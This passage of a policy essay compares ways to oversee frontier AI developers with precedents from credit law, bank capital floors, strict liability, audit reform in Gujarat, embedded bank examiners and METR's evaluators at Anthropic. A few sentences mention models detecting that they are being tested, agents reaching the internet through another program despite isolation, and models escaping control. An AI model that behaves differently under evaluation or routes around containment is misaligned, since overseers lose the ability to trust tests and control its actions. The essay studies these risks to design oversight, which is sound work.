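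Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. Human institutions often fail to make their reasons understood, and people tolerate that more readily when they know whom to hold responsible. Ferreira also holds developers responsible for their design choices, even when the result is inscrutable. Houston's teachers never saw the formula behind their scores, but they knew their employer had decided to use it, so they sued their employer.

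## Rules that work without understanding the model

In Wisconsin, Houston and the Netherlands, officials used a score first and had to justify it only after somebody sued. Legislators can instead require a firm or agency to justify a system before using it. They can also base limits on quantities that a firm cannot easily adjust, or make the firm pay for harm, foreseeable or not. Under rules like these, a firm gains little by saying that nobody understands its model.

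### Explain it, limit it or do not use it

Under a burden-of-proof rule, a firm may use a system for a particular purpose only if it can explain the system's decisions or show that the system's errors stay within a stated limit. The limit can be on how often errors occur or on how much damage any one error can do. A firm that can do neither must use another method for that purpose, though it can keep the system for other work.

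American lenders already have a duty of this kind under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires them to give specific written reasons to anyone they refuse. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that regulates lenders, says that lenders may not make credit decisions with models so complex that they cannot identify those reasons. It adds that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.

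The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that affected the decision. It cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, or tick the closest item on a standard form. But it does not have to explain why a factor counts. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. The statute still requires lenders to give reasons, and since *Loper Bright* a court would interpret it independently even if the circular were still in force. The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement, because an agency that has withdrawn a warning is less likely to pursue lenders who ignore it.

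European data protection law gives people a similar right. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used personal data to reach its result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal details would have changed the result might be. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

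The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone uses a system. Developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people for credit, must test them, build in record-keeping and make their output interpretable to the organisations that use them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for uses such as credit scoring would end by December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to explain how a model produces its answers.

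To enforce a duty to give reasons, an examiner must be able to check whether the stated reasons are true. Suppose a lender says it refused someone because of credit card debt. The examiner can resubmit the application with less debt. If the model's score barely moves, the stated reason is probably false. The examiner needs permission to run the model but no knowledge of its weights.

The law professor Frank Pasquale pointed out in 2016 that regulators can also control what goes into a model and what comes out. For example, they can ban health records from credit scoring and compare approval rates between groups. Banning an input is less effective than it sounds, since a model may infer an illness from what someone buys. Pasquale also suggested that banks could lose some of their government licences and privileges if they cannot explain their loan decisions to customers.

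A duty to explain may keep a more accurate system out of use. If a complex model predicts defaults better than a simple scorecard, a lender limited to the scorecard will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to some who won't repay, and other borrowers will cover those losses through higher interest. The loss of accuracy can be small. Very simple models have done as well as COMPAS, and a lender can use a complex model to discover which facts matter and then put them in a scorecard. The duty also gives developers a commercial reason to make models explainable, as Anthropic's hopes of selling to mortgage lenders suggest.

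Some decisions are worth automating even if nobody can explain each one. For these, Abiri suggests substitutes for explanation, such as published principles for the whole system and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. Review is most useful when the reviewer does not rely on the same model.

A limit on a system's error rate is often a better requirement than an explanation when nobody is owed a reason, as with a hospital system that sorts letters by urgency. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show that its system misses fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000, the hospital would need to test it on about 3,000 urgent letters and find no mistakes.

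By the same arithmetic, testing cannot rule out rare catastrophes. Showing that a model causes a disaster less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million tests, and they would count only if they resembled real use and the model did not detect that they were tests. A developer would have to limit the possible damage instead, such as by running an agent on computers with no outside connection. An overseer could check the isolation with ordinary security expertise. But such limits would prevent agents from doing many of the tasks that make them useful, so legislators would have to decide which tasks are worth the risk.

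### A crude measure that predicted bank failures

After the 2008 crisis, some regulators asked whether they should trust complicated measures of a bank's safety at all. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, compared two ways of measuring capital. The risk-weighted ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, counting safer assets for less. The leverage ratio does the same but counts all assets equally.

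In a study of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 collapsed or needed government intervention during the crisis. The failed banks had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference that chance would rarely produce. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. Herring (2016) notes in *Less Really Can be More* that Citicorp reported a risk-weighted ratio of 11.8 percent when the stock market valued the whole company at about 1 percent of its assets.

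The result was reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One explanation is that risks are easier to calculate at a simple bank. Another is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have led them to choose riskier assets, since the ratio treats all assets alike. If so, a measure that predicts danger well can become less reliable once a regulator enforces it.

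The data cannot show that a simple rule beat banks' own models, because banks still reported their risk-weighted capital ratios under Basel I's fixed weights, as noted in *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the research. In the paper's sample, 42 of 116 large banks failed. A warning for every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15 percent would have flagged 74 percent of the banks that failed, but also 35 percent of those that survived. It would have flagged UBS, which had a ratio of 1.7 percent, and missed Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 percent and many risky mortgages.

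Aikman and colleagues simulated models like the banks' own. For one class of fairly risky loans, a model that learned from the previous five years left the bank short of capital about 50 percent more often than Basel I's fixed rule did. After a few calm years, the model lowered its estimate of defaults and let the bank run down its capital, so the next bad year caused larger losses. The researchers then added a floor that kept the model from using a default rate below half the historical average. The shortfalls disappeared for all but the riskiest loans, and the banks generally needed less capital than under the fixed rules. But real banks would try to get round the rules, which the simulated banks did not do.

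### A floor under banks' own models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for banks' total requirements. The level was so contentious that it delayed the agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. As Forvis Mazars' *Output Floor* explains, a bank must use its own figure or 72.5 percent of the regulators' standard figure, whichever is higher. If *M* is the capital that the bank's model calls for and *S* is the standard amount, then in simplified form

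required capital = max(*M*, 0.725 × *S*)

If the model gives $40 and the standard method gives $100, the bank must hold $72.50. Adjusting the model to give $30 would not lower that amount. An official who knows what the bank owns and how the standard method classifies it can check this without understanding the model. The official therefore has no need to bluff, unlike the less skilled regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's theory.

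However, the floor applies to a bank's total, so a cautious estimate for one portfolio can offset an estimate that is much too low for another. Suppose the bank has a second portfolio for which both methods give $100. Its models now give $140 in all, and the floor is 72.5 percent of $200, or $145. The bank has to add only $5, although its model for the first portfolio may be as wrong as before.

Even when the model is right, a floor can require a bank with very safe loans to hold more capital than it needs, so the bank may lend less or look for riskier borrowers who pay more. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported an older projection that the floor would determine the capital requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

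American regulators fought for the floor and then abandoned it, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*. Their 2023 draft rules included it, but their March 2026 proposal does not (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution Banking Agencies Propose Major Capital Overhaul Again*, 2026). The new proposal is stricter on lending in one way, because it would replace current approaches based on the largest banks' own models with standardised methods (Orrick, 2026).

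For trading losses, where banks could still use models, the proposal would make the standard figure a cap. Barr (2026) objected to this in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* when he voted against the package at the Federal Reserve. The table shows each rule applied to a single portfolio.

| Bank's model says | Standard method says | Required with a 72.5% floor | Required with the standard figure as a cap |
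|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $100 | $72.50 | $40 |
| $80 | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| $120 | $100 | $120 | $100 |

With a cap, the bank benefits from its model when the model's estimates are optimistic and can ignore them when they are pessimistic. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). A floor is easy to enforce, but regulators can vote to remove it.

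### What a floor could look like for AI

The American proposal also contains a rule that may suit AI better. It covers operational risk, the risk of loss from hard-to-predict problems such as fraud, failed procedures and faulty software. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the largest banks would have to hold capital against this risk based on figures in their financial statements, such as interest and other income. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to hold reserves or insurance in proportion to its revenue, regardless of how dangerous its own staff thought its AI was.

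A regulator could also set minimum safeguards based on facts that an outsider can check, such as how much computing power went into training, how many people use the model, and whether it can spend money or run programs without approval. The developer's own risk assessment could add safeguards but not remove any. A developer whose tests found an agent harmless would still have to record the agent's actions and get a person to approve large payments.

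The AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Crossing this simple threshold triggers further duties, though a developer may argue that its model should be exempt.

Developers could get around a limit on training by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by having a model do more of its computing when it responds to a question. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless somebody revises it. Permissions are harder to disguise, but a company could deny an agent internet access and then let it send instructions to another program that has access.

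Nobody yet knows which simple measure would predict harm from AI. Haldane and Madouros had data on 37 failed banks, and there is no comparable record of AI disasters. Their work doesn't help regulators choose between computing power, revenue and permissions, but it does suggest that they should avoid complicated formulas when they have so little data. When Haldane and Madouros fitted a five-factor model to random samples of 100 small banks, it predicted other banks' failures less well than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail.

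A crude floor will burden some harmless systems. A large model that only forecasts the weather might need the same safeguards as one that can write malicious software. Counting permissions as well as size would reduce this problem and make the rule harder to game. Haldane and Madouros similarly favoured giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio more equal weight. They also wanted simpler rules to leave supervisors more room for judgment, though Kwak warned that this could increase the risk of capture.

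With a floor, nobody has to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. But it fails if the danger comes from something it does not measure, such as a small model's unexpected skill in biology.

### Paying for harm whatever the firm knew

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that a company was careless, so the company can defend itself by arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm. Strict liability removes that defence. The company pays if its product or activity caused the harm, however careful it was.

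The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes close to being a rule that courts can apply without understanding the model. It covers products, including AI and other software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. A court will also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harms such as a refused loan.

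A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has ruled out this defence. An AI company could cite the lack of a theory of how models generalise to support this defence. The injured person could reply that the company had publicly warned of unpredictable behaviour, so the danger was known even if the particular fault was not.

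A court can apply strict liability without knowing how a model works, but it does need to know what happened and which system caused it. Establishing this may be easy when an agent deletes a customer's files and the company has kept a record. It is much harder when an unknown attacker has used a model that anyone can download. The law must also specify whether the developer or the business using the model pays, or each will blame the other.

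Strict liability raises prices and may drive useful products off the market, because a company pays for the harm its product does but collects only some of the benefit. A free chatbot that gives good medical advice to millions and disastrous advice to a few might cost its developer more in damages than it earns. Legislators can limit strict liability to especially dangerous uses, or compensate victims in another way. When lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines in the 1980s, the US Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault, using a tax on each dose.

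Insurance makes it more likely that money will be available to pay for harm. An insurer that cannot tell how risky a model is may also charge more to cover it, which gives the developer a reason to supply better evidence. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst AI accidents, so they may refuse to provide cover. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

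Liability gives a company too little reason to guard against a large enough disaster, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year and the company $5 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would not take it. If the law required $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut the premium by only about $25 million a year, so the company still would not take it.

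American nuclear operators deal with part of this problem by sharing the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each plant must carry its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. But the total is limited to about $16 billion, and the law protects operators from claims beyond it. AI developers could form a similar pool, but a few companies that use similar methods might all have the same fault at once.

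The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for some of the risk while it still had the money. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can judge how close they came to something worse. If a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident first, legislators would have to require the $100 million precaution directly, as a condition of running the model.

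## Inspectors, rival experts and citizens as checks on developers

A law that makes a developer isolate its agents or hold reserves works only if somebody can check that the developer has done so. In late 2026, that job falls mostly to evaluators the companies invite, auditors they hire, and government institutes that test models by agreement. Other industries have also relied on independent scientists, campaign groups and panels of residents.

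### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps a promise to slow its training of new models. Amodei therefore called embedding evaluators in companies the key step in verifying any agreement on pacing. These evaluators can watch models in training and question the engineers who build them. In November Amodei made embedding evaluators one of his five principles for legislation.

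On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes assessing the models' alignment and attacking them to find weaknesses. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

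Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can make METR remove confidential details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted, and METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

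Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which they can't always do in a company's report about itself. But they can't check all of METR's reasoning, so they have to defer to METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

### Pay, careers and access that Anthropic can withdraw

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth of it for analysing the same data at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf adds that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. He compares Amodei's plan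 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work.

The Enron comparison fits Accenture better than METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. If Accenture wrote a damning report, it could lose the evaluation work and embarrass the part of its business that relies on Claude. Anthropic itself said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet.

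METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its critics think it is still too close to these companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR. METR also has only about 35 employees to examine a company of thousands, and Anthropic can end their access at any time.

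METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to developers. In May 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic's latest risk report said about automated research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. But METR wrote that review before its staff had desks at Anthropic, and it remains to be seen whether later reviews will be as blunt.

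The small staff matters less than Gyges suggests, because auditors examine samples, and a few people can look closely at the riskiest decisions. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Throwing METR out would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but the company may prefer that to delaying an important model. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, denied that METR had meant to claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight.

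### What happened to embedded bank examiners

The Federal Reserve and other American regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff. They described colleagues who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and meetings where the search for consensus weakened the conclusions. They also thought examiners had deferred too much to the banks, which made them slow to look for problems and insist on fixes. One said they had seen this deference, known as regulatory capture, set in within three weeks of starting the job.

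The New York Fed then hired more specialists. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding why she was dismissed.

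Beim's witnesses spoke with hindsight after a disaster, and Segarra's is a single disputed case. Even so, the examiners had what Karpf says METR lacks. The government paid them, the law gave them access, and their agency could punish a bank. Dozens of federal examiners were also working at JPMorgan when its trading unit halved its measured risk in 2012. Legal force is probably necessary for serious inspection, but it did not stop these examiners from deferring to the people they saw every day.

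METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its conclusions, so other researchers can compare them with what happens later. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and outsiders rarely learn that an examiner was too lenient until a bank fails. METR could guard against the problem Beim found by rotating its six people and having colleagues who never work at Anthropic review their conclusions.

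### Auditors assigned by lot in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. A scheme that the state's High Court ordered in 1996 requires many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

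Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their 2013 study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covered 473 plants over two years. A random 240 stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
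2. They paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as you would expect if someone had invented them so that the plants would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The difference appeared even within firms that worked under both systems, so it came more from the incentives than from the honesty of particular auditors.

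The plants' average emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, cut back. More truthful reports changed what the plants did partly because a regulator with the power to punish them would read the reports.

Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence about auditors, but the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to audit than a frontier model, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney with a standard instrument and no one has an instrument that measures whether a model has a hidden aim. A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of ordinary checks, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or kept its agents off the internet.

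Random assignment also works better when there are many auditors to draw from, as there were in Gujarat. It will not achieve much if only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model and their staff all know one another. Paying evaluators from the central fund would still help, because their income would no longer depend on pleasing the company they examined.

### Plans for auditing AI companies

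The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

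Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what counts as a conflict of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge them, or agree on an audit scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but is right that the accord leaves out these definitions.

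*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding plan. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it considers current best practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach the second level soon, and says that nobody can yet carry out the top two.

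The proposal also calls for each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, because a company may change its model days after an audit. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they audit. A body with government backing would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The proposal calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, but does not choose a method. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, and might gain work from it.

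The developer Anthropic (2026) proposed the plan closest to the Gujarat experiment. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that a government agency rate evaluators, for example on how rigorously they reason in public, and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Funding could come from the government or a common industry fund.

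Three months later, Anthropic itself chose Accenture and agreed to pay it. Anthropic had little alternative, since no agency or fund existed. But six companies that can sign an accord could also set up a fund together and let an outside body draw the auditors' names, without waiting for Congress. If they were offered this arrangement and resisted it, their reasons would be informative.

Anthropic's plan also describes how an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models. In one version, the agency could act only if the developer had broken a procedural rule, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of the danger would not be enough. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also give the evaluator much of the power to decide whether a release went ahead.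 A lenient evaluator would therefore do even more damage than under a voluntary scheme.

### Government testers without legal powers

Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it does not depend on the company it inspects for pay, and the company does not choose it. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, can also see secret intelligence that no private auditor would receive. But ministers set up the British institute in 2023 without a legal right to demand access to models, so it relies on companies to let it test unreleased ones.

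CAISI also works by agreement. In May 2026 the US government said it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, under renegotiated versions of deals from Joe Biden's presidency, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). In June President Trump ordered officials to write, by 1 August, a framework for voluntary reviews. They met the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that the framework was still private after officials had met the leading companies.

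It makes sense to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them. That reason does not apply to the rules about who must be tested, when, and what happens after a failure. If those rules are secret, the public cannot tell whether a company passed a demanding review or a token one, and smaller companies cannot easily decide whether to take part.

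The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if Congress made a review compulsory, the requirement would have real force only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions whether private firms should do the assessing. With only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of auditors.

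That argument is persuasive on cost but less so on independence. The British institute, like CAISI, belongs to a ministry that promotes its country's industry, so a public tester is not independent of the minister's plans even though it doesn't rely on the company's money. Private auditors do rely on that money but not on the minister, which is a reason to use both and let each publish its disagreements with the other.

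The European Union has gone further. Under the timetable in its AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, to fine the developer, and to require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission still needs people who can evaluate models, and METR advises its AI Office under a small contract.

### Outside scientists at the 1972 reactor hearings

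Inspectors and auditors work with the consent of a company or a government. Critics without that consent can still be effective if they have enough technical skill and access to the evidence. The hearings on emergency cooling that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened in January 1972 are a good example.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large cooling pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In late 1970, government engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small model with an electrically heated core. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim safety rules in 1971 and expected a fairly short hearing on them.

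About 60 environmental groups joined to oppose the rules. Their technical case came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, particularly Henry Kendall, a particle physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford, a young economist. Neither had worked in the nuclear industry. They studied the test reports, and people inside government laboratories passed them documents. The groups' lawyer could then question AEC staff and contractors under oath.

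These witnesses revealed that many of the government's own experts shared the critics' doubts. Two AEC staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors that nobody understood the emergency systems well enough to base licensing on them. Specialists at the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories had similar reservations. Until then the public had heard mainly from officials who expressed confidence. The hearings went on into the summer of 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony.

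In December 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. Kendall and Ford thought these changes were far too small. In larger tests later in the decade, emergency water cooled a small nuclear core more effectively than the cautious calculations had predicted, which supported the industry's side. The critics had been right that the AEC lacked the evidence for its confidence, but that did not mean the systems would fail.

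Kendall and Ford could challenge the AEC without knowing more about reactors than it did, but they needed enough knowledge to recognise a bad argument, access to the AEC's documents and a right to question its staff. Very few outsiders have any of these for frontier AI. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to society. No comparable law lets an independent scientist demand a model developer's internal test results, and a researcher who tests a public model can still lose access to it.

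Employees may be a better source, as they were in 1972. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection mainly covers people whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so it may not cover contractors or engineers on other teams. Anthropic has proposed a broader rule that would protect contractors too and ban contracts that stop people from reporting to an agency.

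Even a broad law of this kind protects only people who report to the right recipient. Rosen and Colmar had already told their superiors. Their warning changed the rules after outsiders who could understand it put it in a public record.

### Giving a campaign group the regulator's powers

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, a lawyer and a criminologist, proposed making such outsiders a permanent part of regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992) they called the idea tripartism, because it adds a public-interest group to the usual two parties, the regulator and the firm. The group would have three rights:

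- to see all the information that the regulator sees;
- to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to be able to cooperate with firms without being captured by them. Cooperation often gets better results than punishing every fault, since a firm that trusts an inspector will admit problems sooner, but the closeness it requires also makes capture easier. If a third party also has the power to act, the regulator can stay on good terms with the firm, because the firm can no longer escape punishment by winning over the regulator alone.

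Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million and the fine is $30 million. If the only regulator ignores the violation, the developer pays nothing. But if a group with the same documents as the regulator would discover the violation and win in court half the time, the expected fine is $15 million, and skipping the test no longer pays. Even a group that succeeded only slightly more than a third of the time would make skipping the test unprofitable.

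The firm could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that grew too friendly with the firm would be replaced. A group can also be too hostile, and might sue over trivial faults to please its donors until firms stopped admitting anything. In AI, people would argue about which group to choose, because no single group could represent every concern. A safety organisation would look for signs that a model might escape control, a trade union would ask how it affects workers, and a civil rights group would look for discrimination.

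Secrecy is a harder problem. Few governments would let a campaign group read a model's instructions for making a pathogen. But they could withhold that material and still share most of what a regulator needs, such as incident reports, safety plans and records of which tests a company ran. The group's members could also accept the same security checks and penalties for leaks as the regulator's staff.

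METR's position at Anthropic looks a little like tripartism, since an outside body sees much of what the company sees. But no regulator is involved, and METR cannot take Anthropic to court for ignoring its advice. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's plan, the outside group would have a legal right of access that the firm could not withdraw.

### Residents who questioned the scientists

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for gene-splicing experiments that required fairly strict containment. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off while a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, assessed the danger.

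The city manager chose people who did not work on gene splicing. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, led the board. The other members included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University and later described the board's work in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Over about four months, the board heard more than 75 hours of testimony from scientists on both sides. Members visited laboratories, asked witnesses to explain their terms, and put one side's objections to the other. At one long session, they sat as a jury while the scientists cross-examined each other.

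In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, check that their bacteria were the intended weakened strains, and monitor whether any survived outside. A city committee would oversee the work. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month and banned experiments in the most dangerous class. Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's rules also bound companies.

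The board wrote that lay citizens could "face a technical scientific matter of general and deep public concern" and reach a fair decision. Its record supports that. The members listened for questions that the experts could not answer and chose precautions that would help whichever side was right, without trying to settle how likely an epidemic was. Opponents had a full hearing, and Harvard had to accept conditions it had not chosen, though sceptics might say the board mostly approved what the scientists wanted. The board did keep to health and safety, leaving aside the wider questions that Asilomar had also avoided.

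The board's job was easier than it would be with frontier AI, for three reasons. First, the laboratory stood within the city, so the council had the legal power to refuse it. A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but that does not let it decide what a company trains there. Second, qualified scientists disagreed in public, so the board's members could compare rival explanations. Third, the important facts were in published papers or in plans that the universities could show the board.

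The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would make such questioning a regular part of government. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Pamuk revives the "science court", which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s. Kantrowitz wanted scientists from neighbouring fields to hear both sides of a technical dispute and rule on the facts. In Pamuk's version, the experts argue and question each other, but a jury of ordinary citizens decides. Pamuk's reason is that scientists cannot avoid judging which errors matter most and how much evidence is enough, and the public has as much right to make those judgments.

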